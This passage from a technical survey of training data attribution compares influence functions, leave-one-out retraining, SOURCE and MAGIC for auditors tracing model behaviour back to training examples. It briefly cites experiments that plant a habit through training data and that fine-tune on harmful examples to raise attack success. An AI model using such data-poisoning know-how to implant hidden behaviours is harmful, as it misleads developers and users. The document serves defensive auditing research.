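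The proposed alternatives look for scores x_i and a constant b that make b + Σ_{i ∈ S} x_i as close as possible to v(S) over all subsets. They minimise

Σ_S | b + Σ_{i ∈ S} x_i − v(S) |^p

for some p greater than 1. With p = 2, the result is the Banzhaf value, which is linear. With more than two players, every other choice of p gives a nonlinear score. Larger values of p put more emphasis on the worst errors, and in the limit only the largest error counts. All these scores keep symmetry and the null player axiom but drop efficiency. In the six-example dataset, minimising the largest error gives each copy 20 and c and d 10 each, which happen to be the Shapley values.

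The paper tested the methods on input features of decision-tree models, using 12 datasets. A nonlinear method had the best average result on 10 of them. The version with p = 5 beat the Banzhaf value on 11, often by a small margin. No method was best on every dataset, and the paper includes no tests on training data.

The problem remains without linearity, because a nonlinear method also has to compress 63 numbers into six. In the three-supplier example, these nonlinear scores are all 20 for each supplier in both cases, as is the Shapley value. To tell the cases apart, the auditor has to look at what happens when B's data is missing.

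### Reasons to keep linearity

Linearity saves computation and makes an audit easier to check. If a developer reports scores for each prompt, an outsider can recompute the overall scores under different weights. With a nonlinear method, the developer would have to release the measurements of v(S) as well. Linearity also prevents disputes over how to group harms, like the one that arises when an auditor scales Banzhaf values to match a bill.

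Linearity also helps because each measurement of v(S) is noisy, coming from a limited number of answers and training runs. If the measurement errors average out to zero, so do the errors they cause in a linear score, and the auditor can improve the estimate by averaging more runs. A nonlinear score can be wrong on average even when the measurements aren't. Choosing scores to minimise the largest error is especially risky, because one unusual training run could determine them.

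An auditor should therefore keep linearity for combining scores across prompts but not rely on additivity across examples when choosing what to delete. Summed scores can suggest which groups to test, and the auditor can then retrain without each whole group to measure its effect.

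## Why influence functions and leave-one-out retraining disagree

Influence functions are meant to estimate how a model would change if a developer retrained it without one example. They do this well in small, simple models, but in deep networks the estimates often bear little relation to the results of retraining. This is partly because influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining there, and partly because retraining without a single example is a very noisy measurement. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers disagreed about whether the influence functions or the retraining tests were at fault.

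The models in these tests were tiny by current standards, and most classified images. The figures are therefore outdated, but the causes of the disagreement also apply to language models.

### Early agreement on small models

Koh and Liang got their closest match between estimated and actual changes in test loss in 2017 with the simple digit classifier described earlier, which had 55,000 training images and 7,840 weights. They then tried a harder case, a convolutional network (a common design for images) with 2,616 weights. Training hadn't reached a minimum after 500,000 steps, and the loss didn't curve upwards in every direction, so they had to add damping. For the 100 training images with the largest scores, the estimated and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86.

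Two features of the second test made agreement more likely. Koh and Liang started from the trained weights rather than retraining from scratch, left out one image and continued for 30,000 steps, which tends to keep the new model close to the old one. They also tested only the highest-scoring images, whose effects should be the easiest to detect. They noted that influence functions measure local changes, and left open how to predict the effect of larger changes, such as removing a whole group of hospital patients.

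### Poor estimates in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far this success extended. They began with the Iris dataset, which has measurements of 150 flowers, because a network for it is small enough for an exact Hessian. They measured the rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining while varying the network:

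- With weight decay the correlation was 0.97, and without it 0.51.
- Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.
- Deepening the network to eight layers also lowered it considerably. The loss became more sharply curved as they added layers, which may make the influence formula's straight-line approximation less accurate.

They then tested larger networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each network they picked the test image with the highest loss, found the 40 training images with the most influence on it, and retrained without each one in turn, again starting from the trained weights. The table gives the rank correlations, with the smaller and shallower networks at the top.

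| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Each figure comes from one test image and 40 removals, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could be due to chance. The decline from the smallest networks to ResNet50 is more convincing. Weight decay helped every network on MNIST, but three of the five CIFAR-10 networks did better without it.

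The choice of test image also mattered. For an image with a middling loss, the correlation for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.36 to 0.09. In a small network like Koh and Liang's, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Even there, the estimates were good only for the highest-scoring training images and were much worse for those around the 30th percentile of the scores. This is a further reason not to clear an example because its influence score is low.

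Basu and colleagues also tested ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, and found correlations below 0.15 between the influence estimates and the changes in loss measured by retraining. Retraining without an image involved two extra passes through the data, so as a control they gave the original model two extra passes with nothing removed. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Extra training alone could therefore hide the effect of removing an image, so we can't tell from the low correlations whether the estimates or the measurements were wrong. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of images instead.

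### Doubts about the retraining tests

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiments 50 times with different random starting weights. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth and attributed the earlier trends to a lack of statistical testing.

This wasn't an exact replication, though. Epifano and colleagues computed influence from the last layer only, and retrained only that layer after each removal. With the earlier layers frozen, the last layer of an ordinary classifier is a simple model whose loss has no misleading local minima. Influence functions should work on such a model however deep the network is, so this test may have been too easy to reveal a problem with deep networks.

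On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues got results much like the earlier ones. The correlation was good for a small network and fell sharply for larger ones. They argued that the tests themselves might be responsible, for three reasons:

- Rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. They show two cases that both score about 0.85, although in one of them the estimates are far from the actual changes.
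- Retraining from the trained weights may not stay near the original minimum. On Iris the test loss settled smoothly, but on MNIST it jumped around.
- Removing one of n examples changes its weight by 1/n, which is about 0.0067 for Iris and 0.000016 for MNIST. In a large dataset, the effect of a single example is close to zero.

The complaint about rank correlation matters little to an auditor who only wants to know which suspect training data to examine first, but more to one who wants to predict how far the harm rate will fall. Epifano and colleagues concluded that such tests can't show that influence functions are inaccurate. By the same reasoning, the tests can't confirm their accuracy either.

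### Five sources of disagreement

Juhan Bae, Nathan Ng and colleagues had already offered a fuller explanation in 2022. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, they started from ordinary leave-one-out retraining and turned it into an influence estimate in five steps:

1. **Warm start.** Retrain from the trained weights instead of from the original random ones. A large network can fit its data in many ways, so the starting point affects where training ends.
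2. **Proximity.** Add a penalty for moving away from the trained weights. Damping in the influence formula has the same effect.
3. **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, continuing without an example mostly shows the effect of training for longer. To avoid this, replace the training loss with one that the trained weights already minimise.
4. **Linearisation.** Replace the exact solution with a straight-line approximation.
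5. **Solver.** Compute that approximation with a method that doesn't need the full Hessian.

After each step they measured how far, on average, the network's outputs on the training data had moved. The table gives some of these distances, which are comparable only within a row because the scale of the outputs differs between models.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
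|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer language model, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Nearly all the disagreement comes from the first three steps, which change the quantity being estimated. Only linearisation and the solver introduce errors in estimating that quantity. These two errors account for about 5% of the summed distances in the language model, a larger share than in the image networks.

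The researchers also varied the settings of a small digit classifier. Stronger weight decay reduced every source of disagreement, in line with the Iris result. Depth had no clear effect. A wider network had less linearisation error, although Basu and colleagues had found that width made the estimates worse. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap, so the estimates were closer to the quantity they approximate, but that quantity was further from the result of retraining.

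### The proximal Bregman response

The first three steps lead to the proximal Bregman response, which Grosse and colleagues later used to check EK-FAC. Let θ_s be the trained weights, which need not be at a minimum. The response to removing example z is the set of weights

θ_PBR = argmin_θ [ (1/n) Σ_i D_i(θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖² ]

The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. The second removes the weight of z, which pushes the model to fit z less well, and the third keeps the parameters near θ_s.

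D_i is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the new output for example i is from the old one. If h_i(θ) is the network's output for example i and ℓ_i is the loss as a function of that output, then

D_i(θ) = ℓ_i(h_i(θ)) − ℓ_i(h_i(θ_s)) − ∇ℓ_i(h_i(θ_s))ᵀ (h_i(θ) − h_i(θ_s))

When the loss is half the squared error, D_i is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. The first term then amounts to training the model on its old outputs instead of the correct answers.

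The one-weight model of financial advice shows how this differs from retraining. Its four examples have recklessness 4, 4, 0 and 0, so full training would set b to 2. Suppose the developer starts at b = 0 and stops after a single step with learning rate 0.5, which leaves b at 1. The auditor wants to know the effect of one reckless example. With no damping, four calculations give four different answers:

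| Calculation | New value of b | Change from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the single step with the example's weight set to zero | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Continue from b = 1 to the minimum without the example | 1.33 | +0.33 |
| Proximal Bregman response | 0 | −1 |
| Influence function | 0.25 | −0.75 |

Continuing training after removing a reckless example makes the model more reckless, because the remaining reckless example hadn't yet had its full effect. The proximal Bregman response gets the direction of the effect right, but it still exaggerates the removed example's effect on the single training step that took place. The influence estimate falls between these two results because removing one of only four examples is too large a change for a linear approximation.

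*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* reports how well influence estimates correlated with three quantities in five image networks. The rank correlation was between −0.08 and 0.12 for retraining from scratch, between −0.51 and 0.58 for retraining from the trained weights, and between 0.52 and 0.99 for the proximal Bregman response. The researchers removed training images at random, so this was a harder test than the earlier ones, which used high-scoring images.

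They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one leave-one-out retraining measures. The evidence for that accuracy is good. The evidence that the two quantities differ is less clear, because the study includes only one retraining run for each removal. The runs used the same starting weights and initial data order, but small changes early in training can still produce quite different networks. Some of the apparent difference between the two quantities may therefore be noise.

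### Whether this is the auditor's question

A developer who plans to delete data and retrain from scratch needs to know what effect that will have. The proximal Bregman response does not measure that effect, so an accurate estimate of the response is of little use here unless it also predicts the result of retraining.

Suppose a developer wants to repair a model without retraining it, by adjusting it so that it no longer fits some suspect examples but otherwise behaves as before. The proximal Bregman response describes almost exactly this adjustment, so influence functions are a sensible way to choose the examples.

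The response only partly captures what an auditor needs to explain the training run that took place. It describes how the finished model depends on an example, not how the example affected training along the way. Standard influence methods could therefore miss the 150 handwritten zeros, which the models had already fitted. Better approximations of the Hessian wouldn't fix this, because a score near zero correctly measures how the finished model depends on those examples.

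"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" argues that finding influential or mislabelled examples doesn't require an exact match with leave-one-out retraining. This is reasonable if the auditor treats the flagged examples as candidates, then tests them by removing them and retraining. Checking the influence calculation is no substitute for that test. Grosse and colleagues, for example, showed that EK-FAC's calculation was accurate, but not that removing the flagged texts would have changed the model's answers.

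### Noise in leave-one-out retraining

The random starting weights and the order of the data can change a model more than the removal of one example does. A fairer target for an attribution method is the **expected leave-one-out** effect, which averages over this randomness:

ELOO_z = E_r[ b(A(D, r)) ] − E_r[ b(A(D∖{z}, r)) ]

As before, A is the training procedure, r is the random seed and b is the behaviour measure. This is the ordinary leave-one-out score when v(S) is an average over seeds. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes this score as an average treatment effect, the quantity a drug trial estimates by comparing treated and untreated patients.

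Like a drug trial, the comparison needs enough cases. Suppose the harm rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and removing z changes its average by δ. An auditor trains R models with z and R without it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/R). For the effect to be twice its standard error, the auditor needs

R = 8σ²/δ²

Suppose that 6,000 examples together produce a harm rate of 20%, their effects are additive, and σ is 2 percentage points. A typical example then contributes about 0.0033 percentage points.

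| Removed | Effect, in percentage points | Models needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| One typical example | 0.0033 | 2,880,000 |
| One example with 30 times the typical effect | 0.1 | 3,200 |
| 60 typical examples | 0.2 | 800 |
| 600 typical examples | 2 | 8 |

Real training can be noisier. The rate of the planted habit had a standard deviation of 30 points across Nautiyal's three runs with different seeds. With that much variation, testing even the group of 600 would take 1,800 models on each side of the comparison.

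Testing more prompts doesn't solve the problem. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that all the prompts share one training run, so their errors are correlated. An unlucky seed can raise the harm rate on every prompt. The attribution scores are also noisy, for instance because of random projections, and researchers commonly reduce this noise by averaging several independent sets of scores.

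Pairing the runs helps more. If each model without z uses the same seed as a model with z, and ρ is the correlation between their harm rates, the number of models needed falls to 8σ²(1 − ρ)/δ². A correlation of 0.9 would cut it by a factor of ten. The leave-one-out experiment in *LoRIF* pairs its runs this way. It also uses deterministic software and omits dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. It selects the examples at random before computing any scores, so it doesn't test only those that a method already ranks highly.

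An average over seeds can also hide a change that matters to an auditor. Suppose every model trained on the full data gives harmful answers 10% of the time. When models are retrained without one example, nine in ten never give harmful answers and one in ten always does. The expected leave-one-out effect on the rate of harmful answers is zero, but the developer now has a one in ten chance of producing a much worse model.

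In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose scoring each example by how it changes the whole distribution of results. In a small regression task, they found an example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. They also identified digit images that mainly affected this variation, and confirmed the predicted changes by retraining. An auditor who already has several models trained with different seeds could report the spread of harm rates along with the average.

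### Why removing groups gives a clearer signal

If effects add up, removing k similar examples has k times the effect of removing one, while the variation between runs stays about the same. The number of models needed therefore falls by a factor of k². Removing 600 typical examples instead of one reduces it by a factor of 360,000, as in the table above.

In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the outputs predicted by summed attribution scores and the outputs of models retrained on random subsets. The score dropped sharply for every method when each subset left out only one example. Since the methods were of quite different kinds, noise in the retraining is a likely cause. Bae and colleagues also cite work by Nguyen and colleagues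 in which retraining noise often hid the effect of a single example.

Removing groups of examples makes the measurement clearer but changes what it measures. A test on random halves of the data is close to a test of Banzhaf values, which average an example's effect over such subsets. In the six-example dataset, each copy of the medical advice has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Banzhaf value of 15. A method that estimated leave-one-out scores perfectly would score the copies 0 and so do badly on random halves. Someone planning to delete a few examples should therefore test removals of about that size, even if this takes more retraining.

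Influence functions also predict the effects of large removals less accurately. In the 2022 experiments, linearisation error and the gap between retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained weights both rose sharply with the amount of data removed. A failed group prediction could therefore come from interactions between the examples or from the size of the change, and an auditor can't determine which from the test alone.

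### Following an example through training

Unrolled differentiation estimates how a small change in an example's weight would have altered the model, by following the effect of that change through each step of the training run. Unlike an influence function, it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

Let r_k be the rate at which the model's weights after k steps change with the weight given to z. Training starts with r_0 = 0, and each step of gradient descent updates it:

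r_{k+1} = (I − η_k H_k) r_k − (η_k/B) m_k ∇L(z, θ_k)

Here η_k is the learning rate, H_k is the curvature of the loss on the current batch, B is the batch size, m_k is the number of times z appears in the batch, and I is the identity matrix. The first term carries forward the effects of z from earlier steps, usually shrinking them in directions where the loss curves steeply. The second term adds the new effect of z at this step. After the last step T, the estimated leave-one-out score is ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ r_T.

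In the financial-advice model, this gives 0.5 · 4/4 = 0.5, which is exactly how much b falls when the developer repeats the single step with the example's weight set to zero. The influence function gave 0.75 because it assumes training has reached a minimum.

Exact unrolling usually requires storing every intermediate version of the model. As far as Bae and colleagues knew in 2024, the largest model anyone had used it on had 300,000 weights. Their approximation, SOURCE, needs only a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each.

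Consider a direction in the weights where the loss has curvature σ (no longer a standard deviation). An influence function multiplies the example's gradient by 1/σ. For a segment of K steps with learning rate η, SOURCE multiplies it by

(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

SOURCE multiplies the gradient by about 1/σ in directions where the curvature σ is high, because training has had time to converge there. In nearly flat directions it multiplies the gradient by about ηK, because K training steps at learning rate η can only move the parameters a limited distance. With η = 0.1, K = 100 and σ = 0.001, the undamped influence function multiplies the gradient by 1,000, while SOURCE multiplies it by about 10.

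Adding a damping term λ = 1/(ηK) to the curvature has nearly the same effect as the formula, so a damped influence function roughly describes a model that has trained for a limited time. Auditors can use this relationship to choose λ in a principled way.

When training has several stages, SOURCE multiplies the effects of an earlier stage by exp(−ηKσ) for each later stage, where η is that stage's learning rate, K its number of steps and σ its curvature in a given direction. If a later stage has ηK = 10, almost nothing survives in a direction with a curvature of 1, but 99% survives in a direction with a curvature of 0.001. An auditor can use this to judge whether something the model learned early could have survived later fine-tuning. Ordinary influence functions pool the data from all stages and assume that the final weights are optimal for all of it, although later training may have overwritten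 much of what the model learned earlier.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with up to 120 million weights. On networks trained for only three passes over noisy data, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. SOURCE also did well when they trained image classifiers on one dataset and then another, and tried to attribute the final behaviour to the first dataset. In both settings, SOURCE's scores from a single training run usually beat other methods' averages over ten runs. When they removed the examples ranked highest for a prediction and retrained, they needed to remove fewer examples to change the prediction if they used SOURCE's rankings.

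The choice between influence functions and unrolled differentiation matters less for finished models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after enough training, even if the loss isn't convex. This helps explain why influence functions can be useful in networks that break the assumptions of the original derivation.

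With six checkpoints, the full SOURCE method takes about six times as much computing as an influence function, and the developer must have saved the checkpoints. Because SOURCE estimates the effect of a small change in one example's weight, it can still underestimate the influence of copies when any one of them is enough to produce a behaviour. The extra computing is most worthwhile when an auditor suspects that an early stage of training caused the behaviour, or when the developer stopped training well before the loss had settled.

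## How well attribution scores predict the retraining of language models

Most tests of attribution methods now remove many examples at once, because removing one has little effect. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared nine methods on both kinds of test. In neural networks, all nine were about as good as random at predicting the effect of removing one example. Six did better than random at predicting the effect of retraining on random subsets, and TRAK did much better. The methods were the same in both tests, so much of their failure on single examples probably came from the test.

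### The linear datamodeling score

The usual measure of success on random subsets is the linear datamodeling score. To calculate it, a researcher:

1. draws M random subsets of the training data, all of the same size
2. trains a model on each subset and measures its behaviour
3. adds up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset
4. calculates the rank correlation between the measurements and the sums.

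As a formula,

LDS = ρ( [v(S_1), ..., v(S_M)], [Σ_{i ∈ S_1} φ_i, ..., Σ_{i ∈ S_M} φ_i] )

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. A score of 1 means that the sums put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means that they are no help. Researchers usually calculate the score separately for many test items, called queries, and report the average.

Here is the calculation for four subsets of the six-example dataset. The harm rates, in percentage points, now include some invented training noise.

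| Training subset | Measured harm rate | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3 | 63 | 60 | 0 |
| a1, c, d | 78 | 40 | 40 |
| c, d, e | 21 | 20 | 40 |
| a1, c, e | 58 | 30 | 20 |

From lowest to highest, the measured harm rates have ranks 3, 4, 1 and 2, and the Shapley sums have ranks 4, 3, 1 and 2. If d_j is the difference between the two ranks of subset j, then

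ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_j d_j² / (M(M² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

The leave-one-out scores do much worse, at about −0.11, because they give the copies no credit.

Without noise, the first and last subsets would both have a harm rate of 60%. If the noise had shifted these rates in the opposite directions, to 58% and 63%, the Shapley values would have scored 0.4 instead of 0.8.

The linear datamodeling score also tests whether the effects of training data are additive, because it uses sums of attribution scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of data, in which a behaviour appears only if the model is trained on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. Every semivalue gives the four groups equal scores, so all pairs of groups have the same sum. But training on groups 1 and 2 doesn't produce the behaviour, while training on groups 1 and 3 does.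 A low linear datamodeling score can therefore mean that the attribution scores are wrong, or that no additive scores would have been right.

### How many models a reliable score requires

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* describes three ways in which the measured score can differ from the true one.

One is training noise. Suppose λ is the variance in a model's output due to the random seed, divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. If the researcher averages R training runs for each subset, then

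measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

This holds exactly for the Pearson correlation and approximately for the rank correlation. The paper estimated λ in three settings. The last two columns show how much of the true correlation would remain.

| Model and data | λ | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small photographs | 3.43 | 48% | 77% |
| BERT, matching questions to sentences | 0.19 | 92% | 98% |
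| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 85% | 96% |

The two language models were probably less noisy because every run started from the same pretrained weights, whereas ResNet-9 started from random ones. Language models pretrained from scratch would probably be noisier.

With at least two runs per subset, a researcher can estimate the noise from the differences between runs and correct for it. This correction reproduced the standard score, which averages five runs per subset, with two to five times fewer training runs.

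Noise in the attribution scores also lowers the correlation. The paper shows how to predict, from as few as two sets of scores, how much averaging many sets would help.

The third problem is that a small number of subsets gives a rank correlation that is too close to zero on average. Its expected value is

[(M − 2)ρ + 3τ] / (M + 1)

where τ is Kendall's tau, another rank correlation that is usually closer to zero than ρ. With ten subsets, a true score of 0.46 would come out at about 0.42 on average. After correcting for this bias, the paper got the same accuracy from 32 subsets as from 96 without the correction.

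Averaging over 2,000 queries cancels much of the random error in those figures, but an auditor investigating one behaviour has only one query. With M subsets, the standard error of one query's rank correlation is about 1/√(M − 1) when the correlation is near zero, which is 0.1 for 100 subsets and 0.05 for 400. Two runs per subset would require training 200 or 800 models, which is feasible when fine-tuning a small model. The paper used 8,000 fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 to test its corrections.

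### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicts the results of retraining much more accurately than earlier methods did. Like SOURCE, it follows each example's effect through training, but without approximating the training steps.

Give each training example i a weight w_i that multiplies its loss, so that 1 means the example is present and 0 means it is absent. If f(w) is the behaviour of the resulting model, MAGIC predicts

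f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ_i (∂f/∂w_i) · (w_i − 1)

where f(1) is the behaviour with every weight equal to 1. The derivatives are the attribution scores. MAGIC calculates them by working backwards:

1. Calculate how the behaviour depends on the final state of training, which includes the model's weights and the optimiser's running averages.
2. Go back one step. Calculate how the examples in that batch affected the later state, and add this to their scores.
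3. Calculate how the behaviour depends on the state before that step.
4. Repeat until the start of training.

One backward pass computes every training example's score for one behaviour measure. The formula uses the optimiser's actual updates, so the method works with Adam, whereas In-Run Data Shapley only approximates Adam.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random portions of the training data. With 1% removed, its linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on instruction data using LoRA adapters. MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing. MAGIC was less accurate when they removed 20% of the data, because it relies on a linear approximation.

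Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, repeated the GPT-2 experiment with their own software. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, calculated scores for 50 queries and retrained it 400 times.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar (compressed gradients) | 0.18 |

EK-FAC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.46 for GPT-2 in the causal validation paper. The paper averaged attribution scores from ten models trained on all the data, then tested the averages against other models retrained on random halves of it. A linear datamodeling score depends on the test as well as the attribution method, so scores from different tests aren't directly comparable.

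### What MAGIC predicts

MAGIC's accuracy depends on a repeatable training run. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights, the order of the data and all other random choices, so only changes to the data can affect the result. When training is random, no method can predict exactly how a particular model would have turned out.

MAGIC's scores for a single seed suit an auditor who wants to explain the model under audit. A developer who plans to retrain with a new seed would have to average the scores over several seeds. Nautiyal's planted habit varied so much between seeds that accurate predictions for one run could be badly wrong for another.

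The result also helps settle the older dispute about influence functions. Most of EK-FAC's error in tests like these must come from its approximations, including its use of only the final model. Random seeds can't explain its low scores, because MAGIC predicts the same retrained models almost perfectly.

A high score for random removals doesn't guarantee that MAGIC will find redundant examples. If three copies of a harmful text are each enough to cause a behaviour, removing a random 1% of a large dataset removes all three about once in a million tries. A method could miss all three copies and still score close to 1. MAGIC's derivatives describe small changes around the full dataset, so MAGIC has the same weakness with redundant examples as leave-one-out.

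The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and finding a smooth version can take work. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the auditor then can't score the data used in those steps.

MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as training the model for each behaviour measure. Scoring 44 prompts separately would therefore take at least 132 times as much computing as training. By linearity, an auditor who needs only the average over the prompts can get it from one backward pass. MAGIC was much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single query on the image classifier, but TRAK and EK-FAC need little extra computing for each added query.

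Quirke and colleagues also tried MAGIC on a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of its training data. They fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset of such knowledge, then used MAGIC to score every token for its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This is encouraging because the removal was large and targeted, as a repair would be. But they report only one retrained model of each kind and don't compare MAGIC with a method that needs less compute.

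### Replacing one example in pretraining

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, directly measured the effect of a single pretraining example. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, with four versions for each of eight random seeds.

The four versions were identical for the first 199 steps. At step 200 of 9,536, three of them had one of the 256 sequences in the batch replaced with one containing a 194-token passage. The passage was about a real musician or an invented person, or consisted of random characters. The fourth version, the twin, kept the original sequence.

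Fifty steps later, the models that had seen either readable passage predicted it better than the models that had seen the other one. The difference was 0.039 nats per token for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one, or about a 4% higher probability for each token. The difference was in the same direction for all eight seeds.

By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either effect. The effect for the invented person had almost certainly shrunk, because their experiment could reliably detect differences as small as 0.025 nats. For the real musician, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.079 nats, so it might have missed an effect as large as the early one.

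An attribution score for an early pretraining document therefore depends on when the auditor measures it. A score near zero may be correct for the finished model even if the document had a clear effect at first. The experiment covers only one exposure at one point in training, and several copies or a later exposure might leave a lasting effect.

Retraining tests need control examples even when the seed is fixed, because changing any training sequence slightly alters the course of training, whatever the sequence contains. At the end of training, one group of altered models differed from their untouched twins by 0.052 nats on a passage that the models had never seen. A researcher who compared the altered models only with these twins could have mistaken this drift for learning.

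The final distance between the weights of an altered model and its twin was 44% of the distance between models trained with different seeds. This distance was nearly the same for readable text and random characters, so it is a poor measure of what an example taught.

### An earlier negative result

Speck and Shepard's finding about weights supports one of the arguments in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that influence functions mostly perform poorly. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with LoRA adapters. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful training examples with different numbers of harmless ones. They then took harmful answers from the fine-tuned model and checked how often each method's top-ranked training example was harmful.

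The results for Llama 2 were:

| Method | 20 harmless | 60 harmless | 230 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA (influence function) | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf (influence function) | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Attacks on the model succeeded 90% of the time after fine-tuning on the mixed data, but less than 1% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, so there is good reason to treat the 20 harmful examples as the cause.

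With 230 harmless examples, picking at random would find a harmful one 8% of the time. The dot product and LiSSA did far worse, so something other than noise must have pushed harmless examples to the top. Some may have ranked high because their gradients were very large. Cosine scores would remove that advantage, but Li and colleagues didn't test them.

They offer three explanations for the failure: errors in approximating the curvature, doubt about whether training had converged, and a mismatch between changes in weights and changes in behaviour. The first is convincing because they show that damping can make the estimated inverse curvature almost the same in every direction, which turns an influence function into a rescaled dot product. LiSSA's results were close to those of the dot product. The tests didn't include better approximations such as EK-FAC, so they provide little evidence about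 how well those would work.

The third explanation is weaker. Li and colleagues found that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights by about the same distance, although only the harmful data changed the model's safety. But an influence function also accounts for the direction of the change, because it multiplies the estimated change in weights by the gradient of the behaviour.

Comparing internal representations worked very well and takes little computing. An auditor should try it when the harmful answers probably resemble the training examples that caused them. It may work less well when the answers look different from the examples, as when training on insecure code leads a model to praise Nazi ideology.

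### Grammar and facts in GPT-2 models

In most of their tests, Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples would belong to the same category as the query. Sindlinger and colleagues checked this kind of assumption by retraining without the category. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and studied four grammatical patterns and a set of facts.

For some patterns, removing the relevant sentences from the training data had a clear effect. The largest model's accuracy in choosing between sentences such as "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, close to chance.

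Facts were harder to remove. For each fact, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both things it connects, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless its name was very common. The share of facts the model got right fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. An auditor who deletes every text stating a piece of harmful information may likewise find that the model still produces it.

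They then took the queries that only the full model got right and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the relevant property. The best method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the best results were 35% for a model trained on a mixed collection of public texts and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia.

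The other flagged sentences were often relevant in some way. Among the top sentences that K-FAC, a method closely related to EK-FAC, found for facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the two things in the fact and 19% mentioned both. Similarly, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to use "himself".

K-FAC did best on grammar, and uncorrected gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods tested. BM25, a standard keyword search, found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best attribution method on facts and on two of the other patterns.

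These experiments used one random seed. Sindlinger and colleagues used a filter to choose which sentences to remove, so the experiments don't show the effect of removing the sentences with the highest attribution scores.

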